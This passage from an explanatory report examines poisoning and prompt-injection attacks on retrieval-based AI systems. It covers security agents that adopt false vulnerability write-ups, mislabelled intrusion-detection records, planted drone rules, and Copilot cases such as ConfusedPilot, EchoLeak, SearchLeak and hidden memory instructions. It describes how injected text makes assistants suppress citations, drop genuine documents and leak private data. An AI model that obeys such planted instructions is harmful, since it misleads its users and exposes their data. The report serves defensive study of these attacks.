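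The agent combined keyword search with vector search, a design that did much better against a different attack. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents among 67,941 security questions and answers. Both documents reached the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks with vector search alone, and in none with combined search. When the attack targeted both kinds of search, it succeeded in 20% to 44% of trials on a smaller collection. A write-up about the right flaw matches a question in both wording and meaning, which may be why combined search did not keep the poisoned write-ups from the agent.

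Park and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 on 11 real vulnerabilities. Three were well known, and eight became public after the model's training data ended.

| Vulnerable software | Adopted the poison |
|---|---|
| Well known: Jenkins, Log4j, Spring | 0 of 3 |
| Newer: React, SharePoint, n8n, Oracle E-Business Suite, WSUS, OpenSSL, Tika | 7 of 7 |
| Newer: Redis | 0 of 1 |

An earlier model had adopted the Redis poison. Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs.

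If the retailer used such an agent to check its web servers, a false write-up could lead the agent to treat a serious flaw as harmless on those servers, and the security team might postpone the repair. If criminals ran the agent, the same mistake would protect their target. The study measured the agent's plan, not what a security team would do with it.

### The Verification Boundary

Park and colleagues explain these results by asking what evidence the agent could use to refute a false claim. They call their classification the Verification Boundary. It has three levels:

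- **Level 1, code-verifiable.** The files in front of the agent settle the claim. The agent almost always rejects a false one.
- **Level 2, knowledge-verifiable.** The files don't settle it, but the model may know enough from training to judge it. Some models reject the claim and others adopt it.
- **Level 3, runtime-dependent.** The answer depends on how other software behaves when it runs, and neither the files nor the model's knowledge can settle it. The agent almost always adopts the claim.

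In the study's notation, *S* is the material available to the agent and *K* is the model's internal knowledge. A claim *c* is at level 1 if *S* is enough to confirm or refute it, at level 2 if *S* is not enough but *K* is, and at level 3 otherwise.

A write-up's claim that the retailer's website checks every file name before opening a file is level 1, because an agent with the website's source code can look for the check. A claim about how a popular database handles a certain command is level 2, because a good model was probably trained on the database's documentation. A claim that last week's version of the web server blocks the attack under the retailer's settings is level 3.

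The levels suggest that better models would solve only some of these problems. A newer model knows more, so it can reject some claims that an older one accepted because it could not check them, as happened with Redis. Models trained since the study may well reject all seven of the poisons that Opus 4.6 adopted, but they would still know nothing about vulnerabilities announced after their own training ended.

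Level 3 also depends on how the agent behaves. None of the agents tried to find out exactly which version of a program was running or to test the disputed behaviour directly. Park and colleagues accept that agents able to do this reliably might resolve some level 3 claims.

### How well the results support the three levels

The difference between well-known and newer vulnerabilities is probably real. If age made no difference, all seven adoptions would fall among the eight newer vulnerabilities only about 2% of the time. But the samples are too small to give useful rates. Seven adoptions out of eight for the newer vulnerabilities are compatible with a true rate from about 47% to almost 100%, and three rejections out of three for the well-known ones are compatible with an adoption rate as high as 70%. Park and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each case, so a reported "100%" may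 come from a single run.

The levels have weaker support. For the real vulnerabilities, the researchers assigned levels partly by whether the agent had adopted the false claim. They put Redis in level 2 because one model had adopted the claim and a later one had rejected it. The finding that agents adopt level 3 claims is therefore partly true by definition. In a better test, people would assign the levels before anyone ran the agent, with vulnerabilities that had not been used to develop the theory.

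One of the Dreamhack challenges, dh-47, shows how hard it may be to assign a level to a false claim in advance. All three model families adopted the challenge's false claim when the researchers gave it to them, and the study lists the claim as runtime-dependent. But when the agent used its own tools on the same challenge, it rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it. The definition allows for this, since the level depends on what the agent can see. An organisation would therefore need to know which files its agent will read before it could say which claims are dangerous.

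The general idea remains plausible and fits the earlier evidence that poison works better on questions a model can't answer from its training, but the classification is untested as a forecasting tool.

### The first days after a disclosure

The researchers removed documents to create a shortage of correct information. A similar shortage can occur naturally when a flaw has just become public. React2Shell, the React vulnerability in their test, is a well-documented example.

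The React2Shell flaw became public on 3 December 2025. *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* (Baines, 2025) reports that the first published exploits were almost all useless and AI-generated, and that the turning point was the release of a working one the following afternoon. Baines works for VulnCheck, a company that reviews public exploits. By noon on 10 December, VulnCheck had approved 128 React2Shell exploits on GitHub and blocked 127. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* says faulty exploits can give developers a false sense of security when they test their own systems.

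The problem has grown since then. Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that VulnCheck accepted about 45% of the GitHub exploits it reviewed in 2026, down from about 51% in the previous two years. VulnCheck most often rejected a page because it contained no exploit. Peterson also says that many commercial security products take in this material without checking it. VulnCheck sells checked data, so it has an interest in making that claim.

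Neither report describes an attempt to mislead AI agents. Careless material also differs from deliberately planted material because it doesn't all support the same false claim. But an agent that searched for React2Shell exploits in the first day would have found little reliable material to contradict a well-written false account.

### Asking the agent what it can verify

Park and colleagues tested two mitigations. In the first, they instructed the agent to separate claims it could check against the available files from claims it couldn't. On five challenges with runtime-dependent claims, adoption fell from 100% to 0% or close to it. The agent marked the false claims as unsupported and went back to a plan based on the source code.

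In those challenges, the agent could consult source code. The researchers give no results for the instruction on the seven real vulnerabilities, where the agent had much less information. Although the instruction can make an agent more cautious, it doesn't provide the missing evidence. The researchers also don't report how often the instruction made the agent set aside true claims, which matters because a genuine new warning may be just as hard to verify as a false one.

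The second mitigation has the agent retrieve several sources and compare them. Park and colleagues say this reduced adoption substantially when correct documents were available, but they give no figure. When the poisoned write-up is the only relevant source, a wider search finds nothing to contradict it. An attacker could also publish several false accounts that agree with each other, although the study didn't test this.

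An organisation could instead limit the agent to a few trusted sources. That would lose little useful information about an old vulnerability, such as the one in Log4j, but for a new one it would cut off the recent information that makes the agent useful. Park and colleagues therefore recommend treating any plan that depends on a single unverifiable claim as provisional and passing it to a person.

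### Mislabelled network traffic

An intrusion detection system watches network traffic for signs of an attack. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built one that classifies traffic by comparing it with past examples. It turns a summary of each connection, including its duration and the amount of data sent, into text. The retriever finds the five most similar records in a knowledge base of 2,000, and a small language model, Mistral 7B, labels the connection as benign or as one of nine kinds of attack.

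The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two rates. For any label, precision *P* is the share of connections given that label that deserved it, and recall *R* is the share of connections deserving the label that received it. Then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which equals 1 for perfect classification and 0 when the system never uses the label correctly. The study averages the scores for the ten labels, so a rare attack counts as much as ordinary traffic.

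To poison the knowledge base, the researchers copied records of real attacks, changed their labels to "benign" and put them back. The tool would then retrieve the false records when it checked similar attacks. The table shows the average F1 score on 499 connections over three runs.

| Poisoned records, as a share of the knowledge base | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
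| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

At 30%, the undefended system lost well over a third of its original score. An attacker would need to plant about 600 records to reach that level, which would require extensive access to the knowledge base or a data feed that supplies it.

In a separate run, one or two poisoned records didn't change the score. This offers limited reassurance, because the score averages over many kinds of traffic and the researchers didn't aim the records at a particular connection. A real intruder may only need the system to misjudge the intruder's own traffic, and a planted record that closely matched that traffic might achieve this without visibly changing the average.

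The defence checks whether each record's label fits its content. It calculates an average vector for every label, and if a record marked "benign" lies closer to the average for an attack, the defence ranks it lower. It also lowers the rank of records that match the query poorly or appear to contain instructions. Only the label check had much effect on the results for poisoned records.

At 10% poisoning and above, the defended system scored slightly below the undefended one. Apurba and colleagues suggest that re-ranking sometimes pushed out useful genuine records. Their headline measure, "recovery", divides the defended score by the score on clean data, so it doesn't show that the defended system did worse than the undefended one. They report a recovery of 0.57 at 30% poisoning, but the undefended system would have a recovery of 0.62 by the same calculation.

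The researchers also added an instruction to one of the retrieved records, telling the model to label the traffic as benign. With five records in the prompt, this changed 0.6% to 2.4% of the labels, depending on the wording. With only one record, it changed 35% to 55%. The four genuine records apparently reduced the instruction's effect, but the researchers didn't test instructions in several of the five records at once. In the PoisonedRAG tests, one false text among five passages produced the attacker's answer about half the time, so genuine passages don't always protect the model this well.

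The defence had mixed results against these instructions. Re-ranking could make no difference with only one record in the prompt, because there was nothing to reorder. With five records, it lowered the score further for three of the five wordings, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161.

All these results come from a system that performed badly before anyone poisoned it. On the same 499 connections, XGBoost, a conventional classifier that uses no language model, scored 0.678 on clean data, compared with 0.270 for the retrieval system. In a separate clean test of 200 connections, the retrieval system identified no examples of five of the nine kinds of attack. The five retrieved records included at least one with the correct label only 19% of the time. Five records picked at random would have done so about 41% of the time, since the knowledge base held equal numbers of each label.

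Poisoning might therefore affect a system with a good retriever differently. Better retrieval would supply more genuine evidence, but it would also find the attacker's matching records more reliably. Apurba and colleagues present their system, which can explain its decisions, as a companion to conventional classifiers rather than a replacement. A company that already has a good classifier could limit the damage from poisoning by letting the language model explain alerts but not cancel them.

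### Scoring the credibility of sources

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, such as which groups are active and which web domains they use. Organisations share it widely, so one false report can reach many of them. It is also hard to fact-check, because a report about a new domain may be the only information anyone has about it.

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, in *AuthRank* (2025, revised 2026), proposed judging a report by its connections to other documents. Their method adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom cite each other formally, so a language model compares pairs of documents and estimates how far the later one builds on the earlier one. That estimate becomes the strength *w* of a link. In a collection of *n* documents, the score of document *i* is

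α(*i*) = (1 − β)/*n* + β Σⱼ [*w*ⱼᵢ / Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ] α(*j*)

with β set to 0.85. In words, each document *j* divides its own score among the documents it builds on, in proportion to the strength of the links. The method then lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well. To answer a question, the system retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

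On poisoned versions of the MS MARCO questions, this raised accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The tests on threat intelligence were much smaller. Jia and colleagues collected about 300 excerpts from news, encyclopaedia articles and security companies' reports, planted ten false passages for each of five questions about known hacking groups, and then asked the system those questions. It answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false passages and declined to answer because none had a high score. The study doesn't report results for these questions without the scores, so it doesn't show how many answers the false passages would otherwise have changed.

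Another test imitated an attacker who sets up a web domain for a future campaign and publishes a report calling it harmless before using it. When asked about the domain, the ordinary system relied on that single report and replied that the domain was benign. With AuthRank, the system replied that it didn't know. The first answer might lead an analyst to close an alert about the domain, while the second would give the analyst a reason to investigate.

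If an unknown researcher were the first to report, correctly, that a domain was spreading malware, AuthRank would give that report a low score too, because no other document would support it yet. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who knew could publish a set of reports that build on each other, or establish a good record as an author before publishing a false report.

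### False rules for military robots

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that retrieves rules instead of reports. In a simulation, an operator commands a group of drones and ground vehicles guarding several gates. The system retrieves the three most relevant of 60 rules on procedures, the use of force and what each machine can do. A language model then assigns tasks to the machines.

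The researchers wrote 24 adversarial rules, each of which would send every machine to one gate and leave the others unguarded. They assumed the attacker could add rules to the knowledge base and knew its embedding model. A single planted rule reached the model's prompt for 17 of 20 commands, although the attacker hadn't written it for any particular command. With five planted rules, false rules took an average of 2.65 of the three places in the prompt.

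Solanki and colleagues counted an attack as successful when a false rule reached the prompt. They don't report how often the language model followed the rule or how often a gate was left unguarded. The figure of 17 out of 20 is therefore a retrieval rate, although they describe the attack as corrupting mission decisions.

Small knowledge bases make retrieval easier to attack. With only 60 genuine rules, many commands have no close match, so a false rule that mentions every type of machine and general guard duties can rank highly for most commands. But a person could read all 60 rules in an hour, and the collections in other studies are too large for that.

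The proposed defence, CLD-KB, uses two detectors and blocks a rule if either flags it. One learns what genuine rules look like and flags anything too different. The other measures the distance from a rule to its nearest neighbour in each of the three rule categories, and flags the rule if the difference between the largest and smallest distances is too small. A genuine rule should be close to one category and far from the others, but the planted rules mixed vocabulary from all three and were at similar distances from each. The defence caught all 24 planted rules and flagged none of the 60 genuine ones.

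That perfect score says little about how the defence would treat new rules. Solanki and colleagues trained and tested it on the same 60 genuine rules, and they set the cut-off for the second detector after seeing where the planted rules fell. The published formulas also give known rules an advantage:

- The first detector measures the similarity of two rules as exp(−0.1*D*), where *D* is the squared distance between their standardised vectors. Each vector has 768 numbers, so *D* averages more than 1,500 for two different rules, and their similarity is practically zero. The detector would probably flag any rule missing from its training set.
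- The second detector includes each genuine rule among its own neighbours. The smallest distance for a rule already in the knowledge base is therefore always zero, which makes the rule look typical of its category. A new genuine rule would not have this advantage.

If the researchers used the formulas as published, the defence may in effect be a list of approved texts. That could be a sensible way to protect 60 rules that seldom change, but a signed list would give the same protection more simply. A test with new, genuine rules would show whether the detectors can do more than recognise approved texts.

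### From a wrong label to a missed attack

Suppose an intruder attacks the retailer's website, and the knowledge base contains a planted record that describes similar traffic as benign. The detection system retrieves the record, labels the attack benign and raises no alert. If another system does raise an alert, an AI assistant finds the same record and closes it. If nobody reviews closed alerts, the intruder can continue the attack.

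Apurba and colleagues tested this sequence up to the wrong label. Two other studies provide evidence about the next part, although neither used a poisoned knowledge base.

Attackers can add text to a website's security logs by visiting the site, because the logs record details that a visitor's computer sends, such as the address it requested. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) inserted instructions into 120 artificial records of attacks and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. With no defence, the most effective type of instruction made the model label 68% of the attacks benign. With three simple defences, the same type succeeded 15% to 33% of the time.

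Without a defence, the model also recommended no action, or discouraged passing the case on, for up to 39% of the attacks. The strictest defence, which limited the model to a few prepared responses, reduced this to at most 20%. Summaries were even easier to manipulate, with up to 96% leaving out the attack or playing it down. Pandey and Bhujang tested one older model and did not act on its advice, so they did not measure how newer models would respond or whether an analyst would have followed the advice.

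The other study shows how often AI agents close genuine alerts when nobody has poisoned anything. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five designs of AI agent on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents had to search the surrounding records and decide whether to close each alert or pass it to a person. The best design closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, or about 91.

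The agents were especially likely to close an attack alert when their searches found nothing, as if the lack of records were evidence of safety. A planted record that gave a harmless explanation for the alert might make this mistake more common, but Tsegai and colleagues didn't test that. Almost all the attack alerts came from the early stage of an attack, when the intruder was scanning a website for weaknesses, so the rates may differ for other kinds of attack alert.

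A sixth design missed only seven of the attack alerts (3.1%). One agent proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to reject it, and a third decides between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This design sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. It could also help against poisoning, but all three agents rely on the same stored evidence, so a false record could mislead each of them.

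These high error rates also make poisoning harder to recognise. If the retailer's assistant already closes four in ten attack alerts by mistake, investigators have no particular reason to examine the knowledge base when the assistant misses another attack.

### From a wrong label to a wrong block

False security knowledge could also make a tool act against harmless traffic. An attacker might publish a report claiming that criminals control the servers of the retailer's payment provider. If the security tool retrieved the report and could change the firewall, it might block the provider, and customers would be unable to pay.

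The published tests contain almost no evidence about this kind of harm. Apurba and colleagues changed attack labels to "benign" and never the reverse. They report a false-positive rate, but it pools the errors for all ten labels, so it doesn't show how often the system mistook normal traffic for an attack. The false report in the AuthRank test likewise described a dangerous domain as safe.

| Step | Missed attack | Wrong block |
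|---|---|---|
| False record enters the knowledge base | assumed | assumed |
| Tool retrieves the record | tested | not tested |
| Model gives the wrong label | tested | not tested |
| Tool closes the alert or blocks the traffic | tested without a poisoned knowledge base | not tested |
| Organisation suffers a loss | not tested | not tested |

In the design that Apurba and colleagues describe, a label on network traffic could lead to a response in few steps. The system would automatically block traffic labelled as one of three kinds of attack, slow down traffic with two other labels, and record the rest of the suspicious traffic and alert staff. It would log its actions and let a person reverse them. The researchers did not test this part of the system.

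The retailer would probably notice a wrong block sooner than a missed attack, because customers would complain. A wrong block could still be expensive on a busy shopping day. The retailer could reduce the risk by listing essential partners that the tool may not block without a person's approval. It could also make automatic blocks expire after a few minutes unless a source independent of the knowledge base confirmed the threat.

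## Researchers' demonstrations against commercial assistants

Researchers who demonstrate attacks on commercial assistants target the product that customers use, with the vendor's own retriever, model and safeguards, usually in an account they control. A successful attack proves that the product could fail in that way at that time. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, because researchers tend to publish the version that succeeded and seldom count failed attempts. The attack may also no longer work, because the vendor can change an online product without customers noticing.

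Many published demonstrations target Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails, files, calendar and chats. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft also pays rewards for reports of flaws. Researchers therefore have good reasons to study Copilot, so the number of attacks they have found is not evidence that it is less secure than its rivals.

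### A forged sales report

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether an employee could mislead a colleague through Copilot. They assumed the attacker could save a document on the company's shared drive but couldn't change other people's files or see their questions.

In their example, a regional manager called Alice writes a report showing that sales of fleece jackets have risen and that the company will expand. Eve, who works for Alice, saves a forged report under a similar title, in which sales are falling and the company will close its operations in the region. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot about jacket sales.

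The forged report failed to mislead on its own. Copilot presented both reports, named their authors and linked to each document. RoyChowdhury and colleagues reasoned that Bob would notice the contradiction and question Eve's report, although they didn't test this with real managers.

The attack worked once Eve's document also contained an instruction to rely on that document alone. Copilot then reported falling sales and didn't mention Alice's report. The instruction worked at the beginning, middle or end of the document.

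The plain forgery's failure is reassuring only when a genuine document contradicts the forged one. If Alice had not yet written her report, Copilot would have had no other report to compare with Eve's.

The published replies also combine revenue figures from the genuine report with percentage falls from the forged one, a discrepancy that RoyChowdhury and colleagues don't explain. The replies are therefore better evidence of which report Copilot followed than of the exact wording of its answers.

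The researchers measured how quickly the attack took effect, but not how often it succeeded. With 100 genuine documents on the subject and one malicious document, Copilot's answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and 50 malicious ones, the change took almost seven minutes. An employee could therefore plant a document shortly before a meeting and still influence the answers colleagues received.

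### The confused deputy

Eve couldn't delete Alice's report or hide it from Bob, but Eve's document made Copilot leave it out. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to misuse its access. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

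Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and choose a file for its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics. That folder also held the company's billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

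Hardy argued that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a token for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing records.

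Copilot searches with Bob's permissions, but the text it finds may come from Eve. The model then receives Bob's question and Eve's instruction in the same prompt, with no reliable way to give Eve's words less authority. Ordinary access controls don't prevent this, because Eve is allowed to share a document, Bob is allowed to read it and Copilot is allowed to search for Bob.

Banning the model from following any instruction in a retrieved document would stop it from doing some legitimate tasks properly. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for a sales summary based on a company tutorial, which requires the assistant to follow the tutorial's instructions.

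RoyChowdhury and colleagues say on the *ConfusedPilot* project page that the problem also affects retrieval systems built on Llama, Vicuna and OpenAI models, although all the measurements in their paper come from Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Microsoft contacted the researchers after they presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference in 2024.

### Missing sources and refusals

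When Copilot relied only on the forged report, it still linked to the report, so Bob could have seen that Eve had written it. The researchers therefore added an instruction not to cite the document, using privacy as a pretext. Copilot then gave the false answer without naming any source.

Without a citation, Bob loses his easiest way to check the answer. He may also think the claim comes from Copilot's general knowledge, which would make it harder to trace to a colleague. He could reject every answer without a source, but he would lose some correct ones.

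Another instruction labelled the forged report as confidential. Copilot then refused to discuss jacket sales at all, even though Bob had permission to read Alice's report. The laboratory jamming attacks had the same effect, but they needed thousands of automated queries to prepare each document, while this attack needed only a few words of ordinary English.

### Answers from deleted documents

Like the system in Eric's refund policy test, Copilot searches an index that can still hold a document's text after someone deletes the document. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long the text remained by repeating the same question until the answer changed.

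| What they deleted | Time it still affected answers | Time it still affected new documents written by Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| False text within a document | 74 seconds | 39 seconds |
| The whole false document | 42 seconds | none |
| Genuine text within a document | 183 seconds | 143 seconds |
| The whole genuine document | 164 seconds | none |

An attacker could use this delay to remove the evidence. If Bob asked his question within 42 seconds of Eve deleting the forged report, Copilot could still repeat the report's claims, but the link to it would no longer work. This would be hard to time, because Eve would have to know almost exactly when Bob was going to ask.

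The delay can also expose confidential information. If a manager shares a salary file by mistake and quickly deletes it, Copilot may still answer questions from it for nearly three minutes. If an organisation updates its own system's index only once a night, the delay could last many hours, unless deleting a file also removes its indexed copy.

False claims can last much longer if employees save the assistant's answers back to the shared drive. If Bob copied the false sales figures into a planning document, he would appear to be their author, and investigators might never find Eve's original.

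### An outsider's email beside private files

ConfusedPilot needed an employee with access to the shared drive, but anyone able to email an employee could have attempted EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). The security company Aim Security discovered this flaw in Copilot, and Ravia (2025) gives the company's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

Suppose an outsider sends an email to someone in the retailer's personnel department. The email looks like guidance on workplace policies but contains instructions for the model. Some days later, the employee asks Copilot about parental leave. Copilot retrieves the email as relevant and puts it in the same prompt as private personnel files. The model follows the email's instructions, selects sensitive information and includes it in its answer in a form that makes the employee's browser send it to the attacker's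 server.

The attack crosses two trust boundaries. Text from outside the company enters a prompt that also contains private information, and private information then leaves the company when the browser displays the answer. Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for the misuse of private data inside the prompt, where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a confused deputy problem, because the outsider exploits Copilot's access to files that the outsider can't read.

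Microsoft's safeguards screened incoming text for hidden instructions, removed links to outside sites from answers and restricted which sites the browser could contact. Aim bypassed all of them. Ravia reports that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour could have prevented the attack.

The attack could expose anything in the model's prompt, including earlier messages in the conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved from email, shared files and Teams chats. It could not expose the rest of the mailbox. But Aim's email covered many common workplace subjects, so Copilot could retrieve it for a wide range of questions.

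Aim called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to use Copilot. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that in Aim's video, the victim asks about a subject mentioned in the email. Someone who uses Copilot every day could easily meet this condition.

Aim's description of EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind is true only in a narrow sense. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that similar flaws had already appeared in a dozen products, where hidden instructions caused an assistant to leak private data through a link. Ravia distinguishes EchoLeak from earlier attacks, most of which needed the user to direct the assistant to the malicious text or allowed the attacker to steal only limited kinds of data. In EchoLeak, the retriever found the malicious text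 without the user's direction, which makes the case especially relevant to RAG.

### How Microsoft repaired EchoLeak

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft tried to fix it in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

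Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time to fix such a flaw. One reason for the delay was that the flaw was new to Microsoft, and Aim needed time to reach the right teams and explain it. During those months, customers had no public warning, so they could not have known to limit what Copilot read.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to GCVE (2025), a public record of software flaws. Microsoft said that it knew of no exploitation and that the flaw had not affected any customers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation.

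Microsoft runs the service, so it is best placed to look for attacks, but it didn't explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. Aim's email also made Copilot leave the email out of its cited sources, so a victim would have had little reason to report anything. The lack of known cases is therefore good evidence that theft wasn't widespread, but weaker evidence that nobody ever used the flaw.

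### SearchLeak used a link

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) allowed a similar theft without a poisoned document. Researchers at the security company Varonis put instructions in a link to Microsoft's own website. When the victim clicked it, Copilot treated the instructions as the victim's request, searched their mailbox and sent information to the researchers (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*).

The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters for fraudulent links were unlikely to block it. The attacker gained the victim's access without logging in. In the published example, Copilot sent out the subject line of one email, and a subject line might contain a login code. Taler says the same method could have exposed the text of emails, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans.

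Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rated SearchLeak critical, with a score of 6.5. It recorded no exploitation and said Microsoft had already fully fixed the flaw. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported a score of 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database.

The SearchLeak attacker changed nothing in the knowledge base, so the attack doesn't count as RAG poisoning, and checking every stored document would not have stopped it. But retrieval made the theft worthwhile, since one click let the attacker search everything the victim could read. A control that stopped Copilot's answers from contacting outside servers could have blocked both SearchLeak and EchoLeak.

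### Documents that make an assistant act

In other demonstrations, instructions in documents made Copilot use its tools in ways the user had not requested. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's account of a conference talk, describes a victim who opens a shared Word document and greets Copilot. The document's instructions make Copilot search the victim's mailbox for a particular email and send its contents to the researcher's server. The researcher also demonstrated the theft in Excel.

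Other documents changed Copilot's memory. In one test, the user uploaded a biography of Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. The summary looked normal, but Copilot also saved a hidden instruction to send out any passwords or codes the user later typed. The instruction applied to every later conversation until someone removed it.

Copilot showed the user a small notice that the memory had changed. An administrator would have had more trouble finding the change because, according to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, Copilot kept no audit record of memory actions. Microsoft had turned the memory feature on by default.

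With the consumer version of Copilot in the Edge browser, an uploaded file made the assistant open an outside web address and include facts it had stored about the user. The attack went beyond producing a misleading answer and controlled the browser, though still to steal data. The published demonstrations don't include payments, deleted files or messages sent in the user's name.

They also skipped the retrieval step for the malicious documents, since the user opened or uploaded each one. The memory attack is closer to RAG poisoning, because Copilot stored the attacker's instruction and reused it in conversations unrelated to the original file.

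The researcher reported the main flaw (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026. Microsoft had reported the memory flaws fixed in December. When the researcher retried the Edge attack before the talk, Copilot consistently blocked the file, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce the attack either. The researcher thinks Microsoft had added filters, in which case a differently written file might still get through.

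STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a summary of the official record, lists the flaw as critical and not exploited. The three flaws had the same label from Microsoft but very different scores:

| Flaw | Source of the instructions | What the victim had to do | Microsoft's score | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | outsider's email | ask Copilot about a related subject | 9.3 | May 2025 |
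| CVE-2026-24299 | shared or uploaded document | use Copilot with the document | 5.3 | March 2026 |
| SearchLeak | crafted link | click the link | 6.5 | by 4 June 2026 |

The scores differ mainly because the attacks require different conditions. A flaw that exposes highly confidential data over a network, with no difficult conditions and no action by the victim, scores 7.5, which is the score the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak. The score falls to 6.5 if the victim has to do something, as with SearchLeak, and to 5.3 if the attack is also complex. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 because it judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and that the attacker could also alter some data. These scores don't measure how often attacks happen.

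### New attacks after each repair

Researchers continued to break assistants after these repairs. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four teams had succeeded within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and an agent's memory. Later that month, En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3: AI Worming through Word* (2026) disclosed further flaws after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft.

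In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described CoSnitch, a Varonis attack that combined malicious links with poisoned memory. Microsoft fixed that flaw too. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more zero-click methods, together called ReLeak.

These attacks suggest that closing one route at a time leaves the underlying problem in place. They don't prove that the earlier repairs failed, because a new attack may use a different route. Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send information out. Copilot needs the user's private data to be useful, and much of what it reads comes from other people. Embrace The Red therefore argues that a vendor can realistically control only the last of the three.

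## Poisoning attempts observed in public use

Evidence of poisoning attempts outside research comes from links in emails, posts on public websites and the answers of public chatbots. Most known attempts come from marketers or from websites that spread Russian state propaganda.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding a second request in these buttons. The hidden request is for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it may favour the company in a conversation weeks later. Microsoft calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

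Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools create the links, so a marketing department needs little technical skill to make them.

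An assistant's memory is separate from a knowledge base, so an administrator who checked every file on the company's shared drive would not find an instruction saved in memory. Such an instruction affects only the user who clicked the button, but it can influence that user's conversations on many subjects. Microsoft also warns that an assistant told to trust a whole website may trust comments strangers post there.

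Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instructions or whether the instructions changed anybody's decisions. Its example of a finance director who commits millions to a recommended supplier is hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviour reported earlier no longer occurred in Copilot. However, the 60-day review covered only links in email, so there may be many more such prompts on the web.

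An organisation can search its email and chat records for links of this kind and see which employees clicked them. Those employees can then delete anything suspicious from their assistants' memories. To find out whether an instruction changed an assistant's recommendations, the organisation would need to ask the assistant the same purchasing questions with and without the instruction and compare the answers.

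### Which publishers political answers cite

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (August 2026), Mochizuki and Noguchi measured how much assistants that search the web rely on sites where outsiders can easily publish. In May 2026, they collected 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the policies of 13 political parties in the United States and Japan.

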